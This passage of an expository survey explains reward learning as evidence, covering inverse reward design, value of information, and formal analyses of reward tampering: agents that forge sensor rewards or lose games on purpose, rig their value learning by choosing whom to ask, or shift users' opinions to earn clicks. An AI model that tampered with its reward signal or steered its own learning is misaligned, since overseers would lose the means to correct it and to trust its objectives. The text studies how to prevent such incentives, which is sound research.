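*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, still applies this framework to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, keep the single hidden reward function but tailor the likelihood to each type of signal. In their model, a rating on a scale shows only that a behaviour's value falls within some band, and the bands can differ in width. A stop becomes more likely as the robot's mistakes add up, whereas Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice between stopping and continuing.

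Baur and colleagues approximate the posterior by training a neural network to estimate the reward for each action in each state, along with how uncertain that estimate is. Computing the posterior exactly would mean summing over every possible reward function and, for demonstrations, working out the best behaviour under each one. In their simulated tasks, learning from several types of signal together recovered the reward better than learning from any one type.

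### A written reward function as evidence

Designers usually treat the reward function they write as the definition of the task. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, a paper Russell co-wrote, treat it as one more signal. Their designer, Alice, has certain training environments in mind when she writes it. She is not perfect at the job, but she tends to pick functions that make the robot behave well *there*. If p is the function she wrote, the likelihood is

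P(p | u) ∝ exp(β × the average value, under u, of what the robot does in training when it maximises p).

This is the Boltzmann formula again, where the options are all the reward functions Alice might have written. The symbol ∝ means the robot must still divide by the total over those options.

Suppose the training environments contain only grass, dirt and targets. An objective that penalises lava heavily and one that ignores it would lead to the same behaviour there, so Alice is equally likely to have written her function under either. The robot learns how she weighs grass against dirt but remains as unsure about lava as before. A robot that took her function literally would assume that whatever score the function happened to give lava was what she wanted.

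Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps were 5 percent lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had never encountered it. In harder versions it had no lava detector, only 50 numbers of sensor data for each square. Alice's function scored targets at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, either directly from the sensor data or through a program that classified the terrain first. It gave lava squares arbitrary scores. The robot that treated the function as evidence drove into lava much less often than the one that took it literally. Both did worse with the classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for a target.

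Another version gave the robot two sensors that agreed about every square in training. In the test, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as a target. The literal robot could head for the lava if Alice's function relied on the second sensor. The other robot treated both sensors as equally likely to be the one she had used, so it went to a target that both identified.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot draw a sample of objectives from the posterior and choose the path that did best under the worst of them, which led it to avoid the lava. A robot that maximised expected value would treat lava that was equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 as worth 0, and would drive through it whenever that saved time. The cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The experiment supports treating a written reward function as evidence, but the safe behaviour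 came partly from a separate decision about how to handle risk. That behaviour also relied on a prior that included something close to the true objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that if the robot had described terrain only by its colour values, probably none of its candidate objectives would have fitted. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

### What information is worth

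In the Greek legend, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turn to gold too. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, suggests that the genie who grants the wish in his telling could have avoided the disaster by asking, "are you really sure? even food?" A genie uncertain about what Midas wants can work out how much the answer is worth:

value of information = Σ P(d) × (value of the best action after learning d) − value of the best action now, summed over all possible answers d.

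In the earlier example, Robbie must make Harriet a drink and thinks she is equally likely to want coffee or tea, so either drink has an expected value of 0.5. If Robbie first watches her choose once, it can make whatever she picked and be right with probability 0.731, which raises the expected value by 0.231. If Robbie presses the button itself instead of letting her choose, it still has only an even chance of being right and loses that gain. Russell had this loss in mind when he wrote that hijacking a reward signal loses information.

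Free information never has a negative expected value for such an agent, provided that its model is right and the same actions remain available afterwards. The agent could always ignore the information and act as planned. The decision theorist Ronald Howard formalized the value of information in 1966. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when an assistant built on a language model should ask a question. The assistant keeps a short list of things the user might mean, weighted by how well each fits the conversation. For each possible meaning, it predicts the user's answer and works out how much better it could then act. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

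Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the assistant on simulated kitchen tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the current user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the assistant asked less often when users could correct it after it acted, since an easy correction would provide the same information. Ordinary reasoning models asked *fewer* questions when allowed to think more, and seemed to use the extra thinking to compose an answer. Another language model played the user in these experiments, so they don't show how well the method works with real people.

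Learning more doesn't always help an agent act better. Suppose Robbie has seen Harriet choose coffee once and could watch one more choice before making her drink. Another coffee would raise its belief that she prefers coffee to 0.881, and a tea would return it to 0.5. Tea would not become the better drink to make in either case, so watching the second choice is worth nothing to Robbie, although it provides as much evidence as the first. Watching two more choices is worth about 0.09, because two teas in a row would lead Robbie to make tea instead. An agent that looks only one observation ahead would miss this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their assistant is short-sighted in the same way.

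Much work on learning from people instead chooses questions by *information gain*, the amount an answer is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) explains that this favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can easily give. Information gain can also guide the choice between types of signal. In simulated grids, Jeon and colleagues found demonstrations most useful at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons more useful later for fine-tuning.

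A robot can waste questions on differences that never affect what it does. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal, Russell and colleagues, 2024) points out that many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. With its method, the robot asks only about differences that matter for a chosen purpose, such as how the person would rank the robot's options. This worked better than choosing questions by plain information gain, both in simulations and on a language task. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks about the features that a person's earlier input left unclear and tells the person what each question is about. In a user study, each change helped the robot learn what people wanted, and the two worked better together.

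An incentive to seek information is sometimes undesirable. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might forcefully interrogate a user to learn more about their preferences. The formula includes a penalty for the user's distress only if the agent already has reason to think the user minds.

### Learning without Bayes' rule

An agent can learn from evidence without calculating a posterior. In his account of reward as evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", de Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning can also reach the right values. The agent receives an observation o after each step and uses it where the standard method uses reward:

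new V(s) = old V(s) + α × (o + V(s′) − old V(s)),

where α sets how far each observation moves the estimate. The observation may be noisy, but it must be *unbiased*: for every kind of step, its average must equal the basic value of that step. If the agent also keeps a separate estimate for each state, its estimates approach the true values as experience accumulates. Suppose a step has a basic value of 1 and the signal reads 0 half the time and 2 the other half. Each reading is wrong, but the errors cancel out.

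Errors that are always in the same direction do not cancel out. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a signal that responds to sugar instead of healthy eating. Suppose an apple has a basic value of 2 and a slice of cake 1, but the signal reads 1 for the apple and 3 for the cake. The agent's estimates will settle near 1 and 3, and it will choose the cake. Further meals only bring the estimates closer to the wrong numbers. A Bayesian agent that knew the signal tracked sugar could include that in its likelihood and stop treating a high reading as a sign of healthy food. The temporal-difference rule has no likelihood, so an agent using it could not apply the same knowledge unless someone corrected the signal before it reached the rule.

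## Why an agent may still tamper with the evidence

Robbie learned nothing by pressing Harriet's coffee button, because its likelihood depended on who had pressed the button. An agent that lacks such a likelihood, and scores its plans by what it will later believe, can score well by making itself believe that its task is easy. Everitt and Hutter built a small model of this in the paper that introduced the chess player with the rewired sensor. Their agent treats reward purely as evidence, but unless they restrict its actions, it behaves exactly like an agent that wants the reward itself.

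### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter call the design *value reinforcement learning*. It has the same judge and sensor as the chess example. After the agent acts, the judge assigns the resulting state s an *inner reward*, r\* = u\*(s), where u\* is the judge's true utility function, which the agent doesn't know. The agent receives only the *observed reward*, r = d(r\*). The *delusion function* d describes the condition of the sensor, so it is part of the state.

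The agent keeps two sets of beliefs. The first, B, predicts what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show r in that state, rewired or not. The second set, C, concerns the objective. C(u) is the prior on each candidate utility function, and the likelihood C(r | s, u) is 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise. This likelihood would be correct for the inner reward, but the agent never sees the inner reward and applies it to the observed one. The value of an action is then

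V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s), summed over all states s, rewards r and candidates u.

Suppose the agent observes r in state s. Bayes' rule eliminates every candidate that gives the state any other score, so all the remaining candidates agree that the state is worth r. However the agent divides its belief among them, their average is also r. Putting r in place of that average gives

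V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r,

which is the formula for an ordinary reward agent. The agent has a prior, a likelihood and a list of possible objectives, yet it makes the same choices as an agent with none of them.

An agent may tamper with the evidence even when it knows how the tampering will change it. After rewiring a sensor, the agent may be certain that the sensor will read 1, but that knowledge is in B, and the agent does not use it when it updates C.

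### Losing on purpose

In Everitt and Hutter's example, the chess agent can bring about a neutral board or a lost game, and it can set its sensor in any way. It considers two objectives, the first of which is the true one.

| Candidate | Prior probability | Neutral board | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁: losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂: losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The neutral board is worth 0 under both candidates. If the agent loses with an honest sensor, it expects a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, an average of −1/3. If it loses with the sensor fixed at 1, its posterior for the second candidate is

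(1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1.

The agent will then be certain that losing is good, and it will have lost, so the plan is worth 1. It therefore loses on purpose and forges the reward, even though it initially thought that losing was probably bad.

The tampering works only if the agent loses the game. Neither candidate gives the neutral board a score of 1, so a forged 1 there would contradict both, and Bayes' rule would yield no posterior. Everitt and Hutter count the neutral board as 0 whatever the sensor shows. The agent has a reason to lose because a forged 1 on a lost game would be consistent with one candidate.

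An agent could tamper with other signals in the same way. If it learns by watching what people do, it could alter its own observations of them until they seemed to want something easy to achieve. Everitt and Hutter expect this risk in any scheme where an agent learns values from a signal it can manipulate.

### Keeping expected beliefs fixed

Everitt and Hutter remove the incentive by restricting which actions the agent may take. For each state an action could lead to, the agent compares B(r | s) with C(r | s), the total prior probability of the candidates that give the state a score of r. It may take the action only if the two are equal for every possible reward. When the agent loses with an accurate sensor, B and C are both 2/3 for a reward of −1 and 1/3 for a reward of 1, so the action is allowed. With the sensor fixed at 1, B is 1 for a reward of 1 but C is only 1/3, so the action is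 forbidden.

The test requires only the agent's own probabilities, so the designer doesn't have to list the movements that count as tampering or find the sensor inside the agent's model of the world.

The theorem is that a permitted action cannot shift the agent's expected belief about the objective. For any candidate u and any state s that the action could lead to, the average posterior is

Σ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = Σ C(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u) × Σ C(r | s, u) = C(u), where each sum is over all rewards r.

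The first step replaces B with C, as the restriction allows, and writes out Bayes' rule. C(r | s) then cancels. The last sum is 1 because each candidate predicts exactly one reward for each state. With this result, the value of a permitted action becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over all states s and candidates u.

The observed reward is no longer part of what the agent maximizes, so the agent gains nothing by forging it. The neutral board is still worth 0. A lost game is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 under any permitted sensor setting, so the agent avoids losing. It can still learn, since an untampered reward after a lost game would show which candidate is right, but it cannot choose an action in order to reach a particular conclusion.

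Everitt and Hutter explain why an agent that maximises this last formula directly would go wrong over a series of decisions. If C(u) stayed fixed, the agent would never learn. If C(u) changed after each reward, the agent would pursue a slightly different objective at every step, and it would have a reason to stop its later selves from learning. In the extreme case, it would remove its own ability to learn. The restricted agent has no reason to block learning, because it scores outcomes by the beliefs it will hold after the reward arrives.

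### Cake or death

The restriction is a version of the "conservation of expected ethics" principle in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). The paper studies agents whose current values influence which values they acquire later. Such an agent could tamper with the evidence without touching a sensor, by putting its questions to people who will give the answer it wants, asking when they are tired, or wording the questions ambiguously.

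In an example Armstrong adapted from an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be what has value. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Asking should be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, because the agent would do the right thing whatever the answer. But if it judges its later actions by its present, undecided values, it counts the cake as worth 0.5 and the three deaths as worth 1.5. Asking is then worth the average of the two, which is 1, so the agent decides not to ask.

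A second version of the mistake is closer to the chess example. The agent correctly judges later actions by later values, but it stays undecided unless it asks, even though it has worked out that the answer would be "cake". Asking would leave it with one cake, worth 1, so it prefers to stay undecided and cause three deaths, worth 1.5. If the options were instead three cakes or one death, it would be eager to ask and would give up some value to get the answer. A consistent Bayesian can't expect evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction, and Armstrong requires the same of values. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each objective afterwards must equal its current probability for that objective.

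Armstrong's condition doesn't stop an agent from avoiding information. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easy option or one of the hard option. Cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the hard one, and the agent will find out which is which before it acts. If it remains undecided about values, it will make three of whatever is easy, worth 1.5. If it expects a reliable source to say that the *hard* option is the right one, it would then make only one, worth 1, so it avoids the source. The agent still satisfies the condition, because its expected belief that cakes are right is 0.5 whether or not it consults the source. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are easy", but doesn't know how to build an agent that meets it and thinks it may be too strong to be useful.

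Everitt and Hutter's restriction is close to the stronger condition, because it applies separately to every state an action could lead to. They ask whether it could hold only on average across states, which would permit more actions. Armstrong's last example suggests that this would allow tampering again.

Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent, which assigns no probabilities to objectives. It pursues one utility function until a signal switches it to another, and then receives a compensating bonus. If it expected to score 5 under the old function and expects to score 2 under the new one, the bonus is 3. It therefore has no reason to seek or resist the switch. It also has no reason to protect the mechanism that delivers the signal, and it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. The agent accepts correction but learns nothing from it about what people want,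 so this design gives up treating signals as evidence.

### A toy experiment and the limits of the theorem

Everitt and Hutter tested the restricted agent in a model with 20 states, one for each combination of five world conditions and four sensor settings. The sensor could be accurate, reverse the sign of the reward, always read −3, or always read 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions, with simpler ones more probable. Each agent could reach any state. The ordinary reward agent always chose a state where the sensor was fixed at 3. The restricted agent chose the state with the highest expected utility among those it was allowed to enter. Under most settings of the model, all the allowed states had an accurate sensor.

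The experiment confirms the algebra, but its setup is easier than a realistic case. Everitt and Hutter built the agent's predictions from an exact description of how each sensor setting changed the reward. They also gave the agent two states where the reward signal was known to be accurate, and it used these to work out its prior over objectives.

The second of these matters because the theorem requires B and C to agree wherever the sensor is honest. To arrange this, Everitt and Hutter prefer to start from the agent's predictions and solve for the prior that matches them. In the chess example, one lost game with an honest sensor would be enough to determine the prior. If the agent predicts a reward of −1 with probability 2/3, then u₁ must have a prior of 2/3. A neutral board would not help, since both candidates predict 0. With more candidates, the designer needs more states with an honest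 sensor, and Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens when no prior fits the predictions exactly.

The theorem also covers only one action followed by one reward. Over many steps an agent has more ways to steer what it learns.

Some distortions pass the test. Everitt and Hutter mention a sensor stuck at 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. By their own definition, these pass only on the neutral board, where an honest sensor would read 0 anyway. In the lost game, a swapped sensor would show 1 with probability 2/3, but the candidates imply only 1/3. If the two candidates were equally likely, the swap would also pass in the lost game, and it would leave the agent certain of the wrong objective. The agent wouldn't expect to gain from this, but the formula wouldn't prevent it. Everitt and Hutter rely on the assumption that a sensor stays honest unless the agent deliberately interferes with it, and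 interfering usually takes effort that the agent could spend on something else.

The agent may also tamper if its candidate objectives include "the sensor shows a high number". Every reward, honest or forged, is consistent with that objective, so no evidence counts against it. The restricted agent pursues the average of its candidates, so it would place some value on a tampered sensor. Everitt and Hutter suggest using only candidates that depend little or not at all on the sensor's condition. The designer must then be able to separate the sensor, at least roughly, from the rest of the agent's model of the world, which the restriction on actions was meant to make unnecessary.

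### When hijacking a signal loses information

Russell argued that a learner that treats reward as a report "simply loses information" by taking control of it. Everitt and Hutter's unrestricted agent also treats reward as a report, but it takes control anyway because its likelihood leaves out what the sensor does to the judge's reward. A third chess agent, whose likelihood includes this effect, would expect a sensor fixed at 1 to show 1 under either candidate, so the forged reward would leave its beliefs at 2/3 and 1/3.

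| Agent | Neutral board | Loses, honest sensor | Loses, sensor fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the observed reward as genuine | 0 | −1/3 | 1 |
| The same agent with restricted actions | 0 | −1/3 | Not permitted |
| Models the distortion | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

In a single game, the third agent has no reason to forge the reward, but also no reason to keep the sensor honest, since it has no later decision to make. A second game with the same objective gives it a reason to keep the sensor honest. If the agent loses the first game with an honest sensor, it learns which candidate is right. It can then lose again if losing is good and keep the board neutral if losing is bad, so the second game is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3, and the two games together are worth 0. If it loses the first game with the sensor fixed at 1, it learns nothing, so the second game is worth 0 and the total is −1/3,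 which is lower by exactly the value of the lost information.

Russell's argument holds if the agent models how its own actions can distort the signal and still has something useful to learn. De Font-Reaulx's claim that a "rational evidentialist agent" doesn't wirehead also requires such a model, since the agent must recognise the manufactured reward as misleading when it updates.

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a sequel to Wentworth and Lorell's account of how people learn their own values, cites value reinforcement learning as an idealised version of the same idea. It says people can avoid wireheading because they have explicit representations of their values and beliefs about them, but Everitt and Hutter's unrestricted agent has both and still wireheads. The essay later gives a better explanation: people know how the signal can go wrong. If the left half of a television screen turns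 solid blue, viewers blame the television because they know televisions fail in this way. Someone who feels a drug rush can likewise attribute it to the drug. Even people don't always apply this knowledge, though. A commenter pointed out that some drug users instead conclude that the drug is wonderful and plan to take it again.

Everitt and Hutter doubt that designers could give a machine such knowledge. The designer would have to specify the probability of each observed reward given the inner reward and the state, including states in which the agent has altered its sensors in ways nobody foresaw. If the agent represents the world in a neural network, the designer may not be able to tell which states those are. With a correct model, the agent could maximise the inner reward it expects and would need no restriction on its actions. Rohin Shah has a similar worry about Russell's programme as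 a whole. Shah writes that a model relating preferences to behaviour "sounds extremely hard to get completely right", but adds that it may not have to be if people can correct the machine's mistakes as they appear.

### Corruption that the agent cannot detect

An agent can know that signals may be false without knowing which ones are. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that maximises expected *true* reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. The agent knows some states may corrupt the signal. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

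If every kind of corruption is possible, no agent can do well in every case. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which the true rewards are reversed and the corruption reverses them back, so the agent observes the same thing in both. For example, the shower reward may be false and baking cakes good, or the cake reward may be false and staying in the shower good. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it must act the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Compared with an agent that knew the true rewards, its worst-case shortfall is at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

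The second result counts more strongly against treating reward as evidence. Suppose corruption affects at most two states, many states have a high true reward, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. The agent explores, then settles in the state it believes is best. But the same observations would fit a world where that state is the worst and another is the best. If any of n states could be corrupt and rewards are at most 1, the agent can lose 1 − 1/n at every step in the long run, or about 0.83 when n is 6. An ordinary reward agent does equally badly. Everitt and colleagues conclude that agents that use reward as evidence "are not fail-safe solutions".

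This is a worst case, and an agent whose prior correctly assigns such worlds a low probability would rarely encounter one. The failure also differs from the chess agent's, because this agent does not seek a false reward and would leave the shower if it had reason to believe the reward there was false.

Everitt and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that an ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only when it is in that state. If the signal there overstates the reward, the agent gets no evidence that contradicts it. They propose *decoupled* feedback, which also gives the agent information about states it is not in. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which corrupts signals, and the agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. If each state also provides a report on the other, and these reports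 match what the agent observed, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other values would require both states to be corrupt.

When at most q states are corrupt, the agent can use a majority vote to learn the true reward of any state on which it receives reports from more than 2q other states. Reports from a single state known to be safe are also enough. If every state meets one of these conditions, the average shortfall of an agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero over time. Stories could serve as decoupled feedback because people can tell them anywhere, about situations the agent has never been in. Careful human evaluations of particular situations could also serve as decoupled feedback.

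*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies the idea to a person who rates the agent's actions, taking their long-term consequences into account. The agent can ask about a different action from the one it takes. Suppose the agent does something that adds 10 to every rating it receives. If it asks only about the action it has just taken, tampering gets the extra 10 and looks like a good choice. If it asks about an action chosen separately, the extra 10 goes to whichever action it asks about, and tampering gains no advantage over the others. This works only if the distortion is the same for every question, because an agent that could raise the ratings of tampering alone would still learn to tamper.

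Majority voting has a similar weakness. It works for a faulty sensor because the fault depends on where the agent is, so reports from elsewhere can expose it. If the person who supplies the reports is consistently wrong about a state, the agent will receive the same mistake wherever it goes.

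## Learning that the agent cannot steer

Everitt and Hutter's theorem covers only one action, but an agent that learns from people would normally keep learning and acting for a long time. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines what it means for such an agent to steer its own learning. These definitions also make precise Russell's idea of an objective outside the machine's control.

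### A child who asks a parent

In the paper's main example, the agent is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which to become and adopts the answer as its objective. Banking is the easier career, so the child will score 10 if its objective is to be a banker and only 1 if its objective is to be a doctor.

Suppose the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". It will ask its mother, because that leads to a score of 10. Her answer tells it nothing new, and the child has in effect picked its own objective. Suppose instead that the child knows its parents agree, but not on which career. It will get the same answer whichever parent it asks, so asking can only tell it what they think. In a third case, the child believes that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say.

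| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | The learning is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say banker, father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent even chance | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, with an even chance of either career | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |

The child follows the same rule in all three cases. Only its beliefs about its parents differ.

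### The two definitions

A *history* h is the complete record of what the agent has done and observed. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. Armstrong and colleagues treat a learning process as anything that assigns a probability P(u | h) to each candidate objective u after each history. The average objective after a history is then

ū(h) = Σ P(u | h) × u, summed over all candidates u.

The process is *unriggable* if the expected value of this average,

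Σ P(h | π) × ū(h), summed over all histories h,

is the same for every policy, and stays so from any point partway through. Otherwise the process is riggable. For the child, unriggable means that the chance of ending up with the banker objective does not depend on which parent it asks. This is close to the condition that Armstrong had set in 2015 for the agent choosing between cakes and deaths.

The stronger property concerns where the objective comes from. An *environment* e is a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. In the child's case, it consists of both parents' answers, including the one the child never hears. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if each environment fixes the probability P(u | e) of each objective, and the agent's beliefs about the objective follow from its beliefs about the environment:

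P(u | h) = Σ P(u | e) × P(e | h), summed over all environments e.

An earlier forum post, *uninfluenceable agents*, describes this idea as learning whose outcome depends only on an external fact that the agent does not control.

When the parents agree, their shared opinion is such a fact, but no such fact exists when their answers are independent. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", this environment is still possible and the child becomes certain of the banker objective, so banker must be right here with probability 1. If it asks its father instead and hears "doctor", the same reasoning shows that doctor must be right here with probability 1, which contradicts the first result.

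Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Averaging the formula over all the histories that a policy might produce gives

In the equation Σ P(h | π) × P(u | h) = Σ P(u | e) × P(e), the left side sums over histories h and the right side sums over environments e.

The policy does not appear on the right side because a consistent Bayesian's expected beliefs about the environment are the same whatever it does.

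### A password that the agent can give away

A small change in the agent's abilities can make a process riggable. In the post *rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot controls the hidden part of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who have a right to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. While the bot can send only that request, it cannot affect who knows the password. Once it can send any message, it can earn more reward by telling every user the password and then admitting them all.

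A reader commented that knowing a password is a poor proxy for having the owner's permission. If the bot's objective were to admit people the owner had authorised, giving someone the password would not authorise them. The bot would still need to recognise that a password it had supplied itself was not evidence of permission.

### Swapping sides at chess

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process, as Armstrong and colleagues show with another chess-playing agent. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, white on heads and black on tails, and its objective is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two objectives without swapping the sides, so that it will play one side with the objective that the other wins.

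Each objective has a probability of 1/2 whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still makes the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Against an equally strong opponent, it might win about half its games by playing properly, but after a swap it can achieve its objective almost every time by playing badly. Unriggability fixes how likely each objective is, but not which objective is paired with which side the agent plays.

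### A partial converse

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart if the set of environments is large enough. Both processes give the agent the same observations with the same probabilities, and the same average objective after each history, so the same behaviour is best under both.

The post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains this with a ghost that has already decided on the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. The child still has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, as it does when their answers are independent. But now the child has a fact to discover, which is the ghost's opinion.

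The two situations differ if the child learns more. Suppose it finds its father's diary, which shows that he would say "doctor". If the parents' answers are independent, the chance of hearing "banker" is now 0 from the father and still 1/2 from the mother, so the child can steer the result by choosing whom to ask. If the child instead finds the ghost's diary, the chances change equally for both parents, and it gains nothing by choosing between them. Without an underlying fact, learning is unriggable only when the probabilities happen to match, and new information will usually make them differ.

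The converse does not make the chess agent safer. The agent's counterpart is a world where a hidden fact has already settled which colour ought to win, and the agent's decision to swap changes how the coin lands. If white ought to win, the coin lands heads when the agent does nothing and tails when it swaps. The learning is uninfluenceable in that world, but the agent still swaps and loses on purpose. So whether a process counts as uninfluenceable depends on which environments the model includes, and the label is reassuring only if the fact that settles the objective is the one people care about.

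The designer has to choose that fact. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, warns that an AI may be able to manipulate the learning process even if it starts from a prior and updates it on evidence. Someone still has to specify how facts about the world connect to facts about preferences, which the formula represents as P(u | e).

### Giving up reward under every objective

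A riggable agent may choose an action that is worse under every objective it is considering. Suppose the child knows its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either objective. The child still asks her, because it would then be judged by the easier banker objective and get 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point if it asked its father. Yet asking the father and then pursuing the same career would have scored one point higher under both objectives.

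Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. But every riggable process would lead the agent to accept one if suitable objectives replaced its own and the rest stayed the same.

### What would have been in the envelope

Any learning process can become uninfluenceable if the agent asks what it *would* have learned under a fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent whose objective is written on paper in an envelope:

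- If the objective is whatever someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it says.
- If it is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own.
- If it is whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but the message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

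In general, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and defines

P(u | e) = Σ P(h | π₀, e) × P(u | h), summed over all histories h.

For each environment, this method uses the conclusion the original process would have reached if the agent had followed the default. If the child's default is to ask its mother, the right career is the one she would name, even if the child never speaks to her. Changing the default to the father would make it the one he would name. The designer, rather than the agent, now chooses whose answer counts by setting the default.

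### The child on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one on a small grid. The agent starts with its father one square to the west, its mother two squares to the east, money one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. Reaching the money is worth 10 under the banker objective, and reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor objective. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. Before asking anyone, the agent gives each objective a probability of 1/2.

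The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to its mother, so it treats her answer as correct. Armstrong and colleagues also used her answer to calculate the true scores. They trained both agents 1,000 times for each setup with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state.

| What the agents believe about the parents | Ordinary agent's plan | Score it expects | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
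|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father doctor | Asks mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Asks father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but the career is unknown | Asks father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents can predict the mother's answer. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The ordinary agent spends five turns walking to its mother and back to the money, because its rule makes it certain of the banker objective only after it has heard her say so. The detour lowers its score by 0.4 under either objective.

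In the second case, the ordinary agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor" and leave it with a low-value task, so it avoids both and takes the money. By its own undecided standard, this is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, but it gets nothing for the doctor's objective and loses 0.1 for the turn. Armstrong's undecided agent similarly declined to ask about cakes and deaths when it could predict the answer.

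In the third case, asking the father is two turns quicker. The ordinary agent treats his answer as settling the matter, so it sees no drawback to asking him. It averages 5.2 when the parents agree. When they disagree, it follows the wrong instruction and scores −0.3. The average of the two is 2.45.

This third result depends on treating the mother's answer as correct, which favours the agent designed to follow it. If her husband's answer had counted instead, the ordinary agent would have scored the full 5.2. The needless detour and the refusal to ask are stronger evidence. The detour is worse under both objectives, and in the case where the agent refuses to ask, the parents agree, so the right career is "doctor" whichever parent's answer counts.

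### Tracing incentives through a diagram

The child's problem is that its actions affect the answer it hears, and the answer determines its objective. A *causal influence diagram* shows such effects. It has nodes for the agent's decisions, the utility the agent maximises and everything else that matters. An arrow from X to Y means that X can affect Y, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

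*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to control. Suppose a decision could affect the agent's utility only through some variable X. If changing the decision would still change the expected utility under every optimal policy, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X. In problems with one decision, a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility.

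Their example is a program that selects posts for a user and maximises clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The influenced opinions lie on a path from the program's decision to its utility, so the program may have an incentive to change them. The user's *original* opinions also affect clicks, but the program cannot change them. If the designers instead reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original user, no path through the influenced opinions remains. This requires the model to describe the user as they were before any posts influenced them.

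If the diagram is right, a missing path shows that there is no incentive. An incentive may be absent even when there is a path, because the effect might be zero. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

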